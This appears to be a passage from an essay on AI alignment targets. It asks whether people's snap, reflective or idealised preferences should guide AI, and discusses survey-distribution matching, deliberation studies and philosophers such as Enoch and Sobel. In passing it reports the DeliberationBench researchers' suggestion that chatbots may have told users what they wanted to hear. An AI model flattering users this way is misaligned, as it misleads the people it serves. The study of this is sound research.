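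Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as choices that people came to see as mistakes. Their online study gives a reason to doubt this for independence, because people changed their choices to fit the rule 31% of the time and changed them to fit its opposite exactly as often. The minority who had accepted the opposite rule understood the task less well, so the groups are not fully comparable. Still, some people seem to go along with whatever rule they are shown. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either.

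Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found that people revised towards the real rule significantly more than towards its opposite only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). They confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives with 451 new participants, though the effects were smaller. The test was weak for some other rules. For example, the laboratory data include only 7 violations of the opposite of "choose the same way every time". But for independence, the large online sample also shows no difference, and Bayle and colleagues cite later experiments in which people went on breaking the rule after reading Savage's case for it, as in 1974. They suspect that the rules about combined lotteries are too complicated for people to see where they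 went wrong.

The designs may also affect how people revise their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted an abstract rule before they saw what it implied, whereas Slovic and Tversky's participants read arguments about the particular gambles in front of them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) treats these as two different ways to decide whether a violation is a mistake. If a council first asked Helen to agree to "treat all patients equally" and then reminded her that she had agreed, she might revise her answer differently than if it had begun with the heavy drinker.

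### Correcting someone else's answers

Suppose an adviser changed everyone's choices to fit the rules they had accepted. In 47% of the 468 violations that Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded, the adviser would have done what people did for themselves. In another 13%, the adviser would have enforced a rule that the person was about to give up. For violations of the independence rule, the figures are 34% and 16%.

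The 37% who kept both are harder to classify. They may have been tired, since people left conflicts unresolved more often at their last opportunity (40%) than at their first (31%), though in the main experiment this difference could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, and so accepted more rules and faced more conflicts, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. But some people may have thought that a good general rule can have exceptions. If so, an adviser who removed the conflict would be discarding a view they meant to express.

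Even an adviser who knew that Helen would keep the rule might not know what to change. Suppose she says that heavy drinkers should rank lower, that smokers should not, and that the two groups deserve the same treatment. She could become consistent by sparing the drinkers, by penalising the smokers, or by deciding that the groups differ. The council can tell from the conflict that at least one of these views has to change, but only Helen can say which. Savage could likewise have satisfied his axiom by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2 instead.

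Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examine how Savage got from his first choices to his revised ones. They think his reasoning was legitimate but does not support behavioural economists who claim to identify the latent preferences of people who break such rules. Savage may have been forming a preference when he revised his choice, rather than uncovering one he already had. An adviser who makes the same revision for Helen therefore can't assume that he is giving her what she wanted all along.

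### A minute's thought

Perhaps most people would endorse their snap answers, in which case the council would not need to ask whether they do. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested whether encouraging people to reflect changes their judgments about well-known philosophical cases. In one case, Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that has been broken for days, and participants say whether she knows what time it is. Most philosophers say she doesn't, but many other people say she does.

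Across five experiments with over 1,800 people, the researchers compared ordinary answers with answers given under four kinds of encouragement to think carefully. Some participants had to wait 40 or 60 seconds before replying. Others expected double pay for the right answer, knew they would have to explain their answers, or solved a maths puzzle first. The researchers count only two of 18 comparisons in which encouragement made a difference. Both were in the same experiment, and both shifted answers away from the philosophers' view. Only the result for double pay was statistically significant on its own, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 comparisons. People who chose to take longer, or who said they enjoyed analytical thinking, gave much the same answers as everyone else.

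The council would see this result if snap answers already matched reflective ones. The experiments were probably large enough to detect a moderate effect, but not a small one.

The council would also see this result if the encouragement to reflect was too weak. A forced delay makes people wait a minute, but they may not spend it thinking. Basic pay was between 20 and 50 US cents, so the promise of double pay added at most 50 cents. Kneer and colleagues say they tested only a thin kind of reflection, consisting of attention and effort, and leave open whether a searching conversation would do more. They add that defenders of reflection would then have to explain what the thicker kind involves and why it matters. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) reports stronger measures on another of their cases, in which people are readier to say that a film boss knew a policy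 would make his films worse than that he knew it would make them better. Its researchers showed participants both versions together and, in another study, explained the effect to them. They present their results as a challenge to the idea that the difference is just an error.

A third possibility is that encouragement changed people's answers in opposite directions and the changes cancelled out, as could also have happened in the wording experiments. The comparison can't rule this out, because different people answered with and without encouragement. A null result is therefore better evidence about the group's answers than about Helen's. These cases are also about knowledge and the meaning of names, so they are only indirect evidence about answers to moral questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instruction to reflect did not reduce wording effects on moral cases. That test is closer to the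 council's problem, but there too people reflected briefly and alone.

### Reflecting with a chatbot

A longer and more interactive treatment does seem to shift individuals' views. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before a text discussion in groups of three. Some talked to a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their beliefs, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The discussion topics were public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and live facial recognition by police.

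Everyone rated the policy before and after the seven-minute activity. Of those who talked to the chatbot, 30.1% changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The video group had no prompt to reflect, so ordinary instability probably explains much of the change in their ratings. If that group is the baseline, the chatbot led about 13 more people in a hundred to change their rating, and solitary writing led about six more. Solitary writing also left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

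By the end of the group discussion, the difference between the conditions had disappeared. Participants who had used the chatbot had moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.76 for those who had done the writing task and 0.79 for those who had watched the video. The average direction of change did not differ between the conditions either. Li and colleagues take the similar amounts of movement as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. The chatbot seems mainly to have brought forward changes that discussion would have produced anyway.

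The study's main outcome was the quality of the discussions. A language model scored messages for qualities such as justification, respect and attempts to find agreement, and groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups. The same model ran the chatbot, though the researchers checked its scores against another model and human readers. Better arguments help a council, but they do not show that the resulting views were closer to what participants valued. Li and colleagues say they treat a change of opinion as neither good nor bad. To learn which views participants endorsed, they would have had to show them their successive ratings, preferably some weeks later, and ask which one they stood by.

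### When endorsement is hard to trust

Owen, another resident, used to drink heavily, and his kidneys are failing. He says yes to the council's question because he thinks people like him should wait. He has thought about it for years and stands by it. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously lowering what they want to match what they think they can get. If Owen assumed long ago that no doctor would list him for a transplant, he may have stopped wanting a kidney to spare himself the disappointment.

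Asking Owen to reflect may not reveal that his hopes have been lowered, because whatever lowered them may also have shaped the standards he uses to review them. He can want to be someone who makes no claim on others, and so pass Frankfurt's test. Korsgaard could press him on whether he values his own humanity as he does other people's. But discounting his answer merely because it goes against his interests would be insulting, when nobody discounts Martin's identical answer. If Owen is eligible for a transplant, a fairer check would be to tell him so and ask him again. If he changes his answer, the earlier one was probably an adaptation. If he does not, the council has better grounds for taking him at his word, though long-standing shame could produce the same answer.

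Martin's own endorsement may be a rationalisation. He says that people who damage their health have a weaker claim, and he endorses this principle after examining it. But perhaps he gives his answer because his father was a violent drunk. Doris (2018) discusses cases in which people's behaviour has causes that they would not accept as reasons for it. Martin would then have endorsed a principle that played no part in producing his answer. The council could test this by asking him about a patient who ruined her kidneys by ignoring medical advice about her diet. If he does not want her to rank lower, his principle isn't what drives his answer. If he does, he may hold the principle sincerely even if his father first drew him to it, and that origin would not by itself make the principle wrong.

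Finally, suppose that on Tuesday Helen withdraws her yes because she cannot say why drinkers differ from smokers, and on Friday she decides that her yes was right after all. The council has a reason to prefer Friday's verdict if she learned something on Thursday or was exhausted on Tuesday, but not merely because it came later. Rawls would set both verdicts aside if she reached them hesitantly. On Mongin's reading of Allais, a person will not later take back a fully reflective choice, so at least one of Helen's choices was not fully reflective.

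The council could show Helen both verdicts, with the reasons she gave for each, and ask her to choose. She might settle the matter, as Frankfurt thought people could, or she might change her mind again the following week. If she does change it again, the accurate entry for her is "no stable endorsement" rather than yes or no.

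## Survey distributions as a target for aligning AI models

Few developers have a record as detailed as Helen's two verdicts and her reasons for each. They usually have a published poll, which gives a *survey distribution*, the share of a population that chose each answer to a question. *Distribution matching* means training or scoring an AI model by how closely its spread of answers follows those shares. Researchers have mostly tried it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word.

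### From a question to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out a procedure that much later work borrows. They showed a model a survey question with lettered answers and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter coming next. They left out any option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D become shares of 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. The researchers then measured how far these shares were from the shares of people choosing each answer, and averaged the results over all the questions.

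Some companies do not reveal these probabilities. Researchers can instead ask the model the same question several times and count its answers, or ask it to state a percentage for each option. The two methods can produce very different scores. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested a version of Claude 3.5 on questions about science and health. The model scored 59.5% when they counted its answers and 89.3% when it stated percentages.

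The score also depends on how the developer measures distance. Suppose the council asks how much a patient's past drinking should count against them. In a telephone survey, 40% of residents say "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". After a deliberative poll, the shares are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Call the snap shares p and the considered shares q.

*Total variation distance* is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

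½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20.

*Jensen-Shannon distance* compares p and q with their average, m, which here is 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%. First comes a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) = 0.044.

The distance is the square root of this, or 0.21. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

*Wasserstein distance* also measures how far answers must move along the scale. One way to turn p into q with the least total movement is to move 10% of residents from "a great deal" to "not much", which is two steps, and another 10% from "a great deal" to "not at all", which is three. The average over all residents is (0.10 × 2) + (0.10 × 3) = 0.5 steps.

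Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance because survey answers usually have an order. If everyone in town says "a great deal", total variation treats a model that always says "a fair amount" as no better than one that always says "not at all". Wasserstein distance puts them one step and three steps away. To get a score between 0 and 1, the researchers divided the distance by its largest possible value, which is N − 1 for N options, and subtracted the result from 1:

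1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83.

So a model that matched the town's considered opinions perfectly would lose 0.17 when scored against the telephone poll. Training it to score higher would push it towards the snap answers.

Two other imaginary models show how hard it is to interpret 0.83:

| Model's answers | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/30/30/20, matching the considered shares | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.5 steps | 0.83 |
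| 25/25/25/25, choosing at random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 steps | 0.83 |
| 0/100/0/0, always "a fair amount" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.8 steps | 0.73 |

A model that picks answers at random scores as well against the poll as one that matches what residents think after a weekend of discussion. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) makes the related point that a high score shows only that two distributions have similar shapes, and their most likely answers may still differ. In the council's example, "a great deal" is the most common quick answer but ties for the least common considered answer.

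### The first two datasets

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions that Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had asked its survey panel. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study came closer to the public's overall opinions than any model did.

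Models fine-tuned on people's ratings of their replies tended to score worse. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. On contentious topics, it gave roughly the most common answer among liberals and moderates, but without the disagreement within those groups. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two international surveys, and they score similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. They tested a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.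 When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

Asking the model how a Russian would answer made its answers more like Russians' overall, but sometimes produced a caricature. For example, it gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians say.

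Durmus and colleagues hoped their measurements would help developers build models that reflect more than the views of privileged groups. Santurkar and colleagues also worried about who gets left out, but warned against treating their score as a benchmark to optimise. They said that matching the public exactly might not be desirable, because the model could also copy people's biases.

### Training a model to match

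Researchers have since trained models to match surveys more closely, usually so that the models can stand in for respondents. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, start with a small sample of real answers. They describe a respondent's background to the model, read off its probability for each answer, and adjust the model to reduce

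Σ P(model) log[P(model)/P(survey)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero only when the model's share for each answer equals the survey's. A second stage of training teaches the model how answers differ between otherwise similar people, such as rural and urban residents.

Averaged over five surveys, one model's answers were 0.808 steps from the true shares before any training. Ordinary training on the sample reduced this to 0.121 steps, and the two-stage method reduced it to 0.106. The sample itself was only 0.135 steps from the true shares, so publishing it without using a model would have been almost as accurate as ordinary training. The two-stage method improved more on the sample, and the researchers estimate that it could reduce the number of real answers needed by 53–69%.

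Kambhatla and colleagues correct a model's output without changing the model. For example, a model might predict that 60% of people trust doctors "a lot" when the real figure is 25%. A regression can learn from such pairs how to adjust other predictions. Across 15 models and three surveys, this raised the score by an average of 16.3 percentage points, and one to ten real distributions could be enough to make the correction useful. However, the correction improved the match for some demographic groups and worsened it for others.

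Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that models trained to match survey distributions also did well on new questions in the same domain. Whether the matching carried over to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related, as politics is to trust in institutions. The training could also weaken other abilities, including creativity. A developer who wants a general assistant would have to check for these losses, which a pollster might never notice.

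Even a close match to a survey's totals is weak evidence that a model is right about individuals. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose models did not reliably reproduce survey results, especially for under-represented groups, and that training on survey data helped. In one test, a small model, Mistral-7B, predicted whether people's attitudes were positive, neutral or negative. Its group totals were almost equally accurate with a few examples in its prompt (0.302 steps from the real ones) and after training (0.297 steps), but its accuracy about individuals rose from 40% to 57%. A model could likewise reproduce the council's tally while getting Helen and Martin the wrong way round.

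### Models are sensitive to wording too

Comparisons between a model's answers and people's depend on the prompt as well as the poll's wording. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A model's answers could therefore seem to match a different country's only because the question's format had changed.

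Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options reordered and reported that their results held, so the problem may depend on the model and on what researchers want to conclude. Khan and colleagues say that survey-based tests may work in particular circumstances. They recommend that researchers commit to a method in advance and look for conditions under which their own results fail.

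Leaving out a neutral option can change the preferences a model appears to have. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others, using questions that made it choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they gave the model a four-point scale with no middle. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

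Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found something similar when they compared the values 24 models stated with the choices those models made in dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the questions about values allowed answers such as "depends". When the dilemmas also allowed such answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they made so few firm choices.

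The council's yes-or-no question also forces residents to choose even if they think the patients' claims are equal. If a developer reports that a model's answers match the residents', the match may partly reflect how the model and the residents respond to being forced to choose.

### Predicting the public and being guided by it

Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) tested whether a model can predict survey results. Pew gave Claude Opus 4.6 detailed profiles of people and compared the simulated answers with those of real Americans on nearly 300 questions. The average error was 12 percentage points, and the error was more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. The simulation put Donald Trump's approval rating at 46%, when it was actually 34%. It also predicted that 86% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning people would call billionaires bad for the country, when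 the real figure was 45%.

On nearly half the questions, at least one of the available answers got no simulated respondents. On abortion, real Americans split 23/37/28/11 percent between legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most and illegal in all. The simulated split was 13/49/37/0. The simulation nearly matched the total for the two "legal" answers (62% against 60%), but no simulated respondent wanted abortion illegal in all cases. OpinionQA's formula would still give the simulation about 0.92 on this question, well above the 0.83 for a model that matched the town's considered opinions in the council's example.

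Pew found that the errors also depended on the model. Opus made the public look more moderate than it is, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made it look more extreme. Newer models and models trained on survey data may be more accurate.

But accurate predictions would not show that a model should act on them. A doctor at the council's hospital may know that most residents want heavy drinkers to wait longer and still treat every patient alike. Similarly, a model could correctly report that 60% of residents said yes without ranking anyone lower. If Pew's error fell to zero, the council could skip its telephone poll, but it would still have to decide whether to follow the predicted result.

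Developers can blur this distinction unintentionally. Kambhatla and colleagues correct a model's prediction without changing its other behaviour. Huang and colleagues adjust a model until its own answers follow the survey. This makes it a better forecasting tool, but someone who used it as an adviser might be taking a forecast as advice.

### The case for matching

Language models already answer questions about values, and many people get their answers from the same model. Durmus and colleagues worry that a model which favours some groups' opinions could promote a dominant worldview and make people's beliefs more alike. A model whose answers matched a survey's would at least represent a population its developer could name.

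Matching the survey distribution also preserves disagreement. Kambhatla and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming that each demographic group has one correct answer, even though members of a group disagree. If the council's assistant always gave the majority's view on drinkers, it would turn a 60–40 split into 100–0, much as text-davinci-003 did with liberals' opinions.

Supporters can add that matching survey distributions leaves less to the developer's judgment. Outsiders can check a survey's questions and sample more easily than an engineer's sense of what is reasonable. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from a similar concern, that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

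This last advantage is smaller than it looks, because somebody still has to choose the population, the questions and the distance measure. Santurkar and colleagues note that a model cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Even within one population, a developer who wants to match Americans' views on helping the poor has to choose between their answers about "assistance to the poor" and about "welfare". Matching does not remove these choices, but it helps by making them easier for outsiders to see.

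### Objections and replies

A model trained to match the distribution of survey answers reproduces the effects of whatever shaped those answers, including respondents' moods and the wording of the questions. If a town's answers split 60–40, the model would learn the same distribution whether residents firmly disagree with each other or every resident wavers between the two answers.

Developers can reduce this problem by asking people more than once, using several wordings, and leaving out questions on which the answers shift a lot. These steps deal well with random error, but they also change the target. A developer who filters and averages the answers is using the poll to estimate something else rather than matching it, and has to say whether the new target is a stable snap answer, a considered opinion or another quantity.

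More basically, a spread of answers does not determine what a system should do. Suppose the council's kidney system exactly matches the town's 60–40 split in favour of ranking heavy drinkers lower, and a heavy drinker joins the waiting list. The system could rank drinkers lower in a random 60% of cases, but then two identical patients might get different treatment. It could always follow the majority, but then a 51–49 split would have led to the same decision, and there would have been no need to match the exact shares. It could apply 60% of the full penalty, but perhaps no resident wanted that compromise.

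A lottery can be fair when patients have equal claims. But that is a reason to give the patients equal chances, however many residents said yes on the telephone, so it doesn't support the random option.

A better reply is that many models do not have to make such decisions. If a resident asks a chatbot what the town thinks about drinkers and transplants, it should report the spread of answers, preferably with the reasons on each side. But a chatbot can do this without making its own recommendations in the same proportions.

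Common opinion can also be wrong. In Pew's surveys, only 52% of Americans correctly identified a right guaranteed by the First Amendment, so a model that matched their answers would get the question wrong about half the time. Supporters of matching would presumably limit it to questions about values, but answers to those questions can also depend on factual beliefs. Helen's yes rested partly on a belief about how long drinkers' transplants last, and a model trained on her answer would copy the effect of that belief even though nobody had checked whether it was true.

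Even values that people agree on may be a bad target, and Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example of something a model should not match. A developer could rule out answers that violate basic rights and match the public on everything else. This seems sensible, but the developer would then decide which answers violate basic rights, and matching was supposed to limit that kind of discretion.

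Supporters can fairly respond that developers make moral mistakes too, and that a public survey might expose them. This is a strong reason to consult the public but a weaker reason to make a model copy the public's answers, because a developer can learn from a gap between a model and a survey without closing it. If the council's assistant scores 0.83, the useful next step is to find out whether the assistant ignored a concern residents have or used a fact they don't know.

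### Comparing a model's influence with deliberation

Developers can also examine how a model changes people's opinions, rather than which opinions it expresses. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes an experiment in which 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals before and after talking to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters of the participants discussed the policies, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers compared the average change on each of 65 proposals with the change in deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023.

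Where deliberation had raised support for a proposal, conversations with a model tended to raise it too. This association was statistically significant both for proposals about American politics and for those about chatbots. It did not appear among people who had talked with a model about travel, so using a chatbot or answering the questions twice does not explain it. The resemblance is rather surprising, because the conversations lasted ten minutes on average and the deliberation lasted a weekend.

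But conversations with a model did not bring people closer together. In the deliberative polls, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings had fallen by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. In the model conversations, the gap grew by 0.03 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Participants' opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

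Opinion changes that shift the average by similar amounts can either narrow or widen disagreement. Suppose Helen rates a proposal at 2 and Martin rates it at 8. If deliberation moves Helen to 4, the average rises from 5 to 6 and the gap between them shrinks from six points to four. If a chatbot instead moves Martin to 10, the average also rises to 6, but the gap grows to eight.

The standard in this test is the considered opinion of people who attended earlier events, which is limited by who came and what the organisers told them. The participants' own final ratings are closer to considered opinions than answers to a telephone poll are, since they had a chance to hear arguments, but nobody ensured that the arguments were balanced. Hewitt and colleagues argue that influence in the same direction as deliberation is some evidence that a model is helping people to think, but they do not want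 developers to train models towards it. A model could produce the same changes by different means, or its influence could differ from an old poll's results because it had better information.

The experiment does not require a model to share the public's opinions. In the council's drinking example, an assistant would do well by this standard if it helped move residents' answers from the snap shares towards the considered shares, even if its own answers scored only 0.83 against the telephone poll.

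### Simulated assemblies

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, randomly selected people study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The researchers drew citizen profiles from American census data and had a language model simulate the citizens' preferences between pairs of outcomes. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the resulting vote shares. On pairs it had not seen in training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before training. Its political bias also visibly fell.

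This is still distribution matching, with simulated people in place of surveyed ones. The researchers chose an assembly because deliberation can produce balanced and informed judgments, but their pipeline goes from drawing the profiles to collecting the preferences without a deliberation step. Because no citizen learned anything or had the chance to disown a vote, the votes are best understood as predictions of snap answers.

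The 90.6% also measures agreement with the simulation, not with real Americans. Suppose the simulated majority matched the real one on 80% of pairs, and the trained model's errors were unrelated to the simulation's. The model would then agree with the real majority on (0.906 × 0.8) + (0.094 × 0.2), or about 74% of pairs. By the same calculation, it would have started at about 64%, so training would have improved agreement by 10 points instead of 17. Pew's results make errors in the simulation a serious concern, especially where a model exaggerates differences between groups.

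A developer could improve this target by having the simulated citizens read a briefing and argue before they vote. The result would be a prediction of considered opinion. To check its accuracy, the developer would need to compare it with what real people concluded after a similar process.

### OpenAI's public-input work

OpenAI has asked people about the Model Spec, the document containing the rules its models follow. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public input as one way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In the 2025 survey, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. A model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content,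 and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

OpenAI used these rankings as evidence about how to revise its Model Spec, rather than training its models to reproduce them. Its researchers looked for patterns in the disagreements, turned them into proposed changes and sent these to internal review. The company adopted some and rejected or postponed others. The alignment target remained a set of principles. This avoids the problem of acting on a 60–40 split, since a principle can specify what a model should do, but it leaves the final decision with the company.

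The rankings were closer to snap answers than to considered opinions. Participants had to give reasons, but they received no balanced briefing and did not discuss the prompts with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged replies in isolation, for example assessing erotica without having to consider children's safety, and that better methods would give them more time to deliberate. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant.

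In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons behind the rankings with the same participants. After ranking the replies to a prompt, people rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could write their own. The full dataset keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including ones that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and none of those kept for this prompt are about religion.

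These criteria are more informative than a tally because they could distinguish someone who reasons like Helen from someone who reasons like Martin. But turning them into a score requires decisions that no participant made. In the full version, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated an average of 5 therefore counts for 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated 10.

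In a follow-up study with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. So the criteria capture something people care about, although they predict a group's preferences better than one person's. Hitzig and colleagues warn that models trained to raise the score might produce long replies that meet the criteria only superficially, and they recommend using the score mainly for diagnosis and research.

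CoVal records the reasons people give for their snap preferences. Those reasons could be a starting point for reflective endorsement, but the participants never had to examine how their criteria conflicted. Language models and human reviewers removed the conflicts from the shorter list of criteria for each prompt, which tends to favour the dominant views among participants. The follow-up study brought back 685 of the original participants to rank new replies. The researchers could also have shown them the shorter lists and asked whether they stood by them, to learn which of the remaining criteria people endorsed.

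## Reasons for and against idealising preferences

A developer who cannot ask people which reasons they stand by might instead try to work out what they would want if they were better informed. Many philosophers think these hypothetical wants matter more than actual ones, partly because people are often disappointed when they get what they wanted. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail.

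Idealisation can be written as a function. It takes a person's actual attitudes, A, and a set of conditions, C, such as knowing all the relevant facts. It returns the attitudes, H, that the person would have under those conditions:

H = f(A, C).

Helen and Martin can therefore have different idealised preferences under the same conditions, and Helen can have a different one for every C.

### Three sets of conditions

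The best-known proposals are *full-information theories*, which hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew enough. Most of them concern a person's own good, so applying them to a policy about other people's kidneys goes somewhat beyond their intended scope.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive criticism by facts and logic. In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant available information vividly to mind, without anyone praising, blaming or rewarding her. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), imagined a fully informed version of the person who makes no errors of reasoning, and asked what this adviser would want the actual person to want. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), asked what people would desire to desire if they imagined it as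 fully as possible. As Sobel points out, Lewis required a perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

It matters whether the idealised person gives advice or sets an example. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, borrows a case from the philosopher Michael Smith. A squash player loses so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But the real player may lash out if he gets that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court politely.

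Suppose Helen says yes to the council's question because she believes that drinkers' transplants usually fail, and suppose she has never known anyone who was dependent on alcohol. The three proposals could then lead to three different policies:

| Conditions | What changes | Helen's possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and logic (Brandt) | She keeps in mind that alcohol dependency is associated with about 1.4 times the usual failure rate | A small penalty for dependent drinkers |
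| Imaginative acquaintance (Lewis) | She vividly imagines years of addiction, then dialysis, then being told to wait longer | No penalty |
| A fully informed adviser (Railton) | The adviser also knows that the actual Helen cannot tell a heavy drinker from a dependent one | Leave the ranking to doctors |

These answers are invented, and a different Helen might give the same one each time. But the conditions could lead her to different answers, because learning a failure rate may not affect how she feels about drinkers, while imagining an addict's life may change how much the failure rate matters to her.

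This difference could change the result of the council's poll. Suppose again that 35 of the 60 residents who say yes reason like Helen, and that nobody else's answer depends on the conditions. Then 60% favour some penalty under Brandt's conditions, but only 25% do under Lewis's. The council could announce either figure as what informed residents would want.

### Enoch's watch

David Enoch asked why anyone should move from actual to idealised wants in the first place. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, was criticising theories on which people's responses make things valuable. On such a theory, the better-informed Helen's preference for equal treatment isn't just a sign that equal treatment is worth having. It is what makes equal treatment worth having, at least for her. The argument has five premises:

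1. A theory that replaces actual responses with idealised ones needs a reason for doing so.
2. The natural reason for improving the conditions of a response is to make it a better guide to some fact that does not depend on it.
3. If responses constitute value, there is no independent fact about value for them to track.
4. The natural reason is therefore unavailable to these theories.
5. The other reasons that defenders have given do not work either.

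Enoch concludes that the idealisation is ad hoc.

The second premise rests on a comparison with a watch. People charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and a flat battery could not make the watch wrong.

The argument depends heavily on its fifth premise. An obvious alternative reason to idealise preferences is that doing so gives more believable verdicts, since a theory based on actual wants seems to imply that people benefit from marriages they want, even if those marriages make them miserable. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but objects that many different theories could be built to fit the same verdicts, so a good fit cannot be the only reason to accept a theory.

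Lewis defends idealising preferences by appealing to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something is good, they try to imagine it more fully and trust what they then want. Enoch answers that this practice makes most sense if people believe, perhaps wrongly, that careful imagining helps them detect value that is already there.

Enoch concedes that the objection is weaker against a theorist who admits that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers idealised wants as a replacement for it. As Sobel notes, Brandt, Railton and Lewis all presented their theories in roughly this way, so the objection applies to fewer theories than it first seems to.

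The council could also avoid the problem by treating the informed Helen's answer only as evidence about something else, such as whether a policy is fair. There would then be an independent fact to track, and the reasoning about the watch would apply. The council needs to answer Enoch's question only if it claims that drinkers should have equal priority simply because informed residents would want that.

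### Sobel's ice cream

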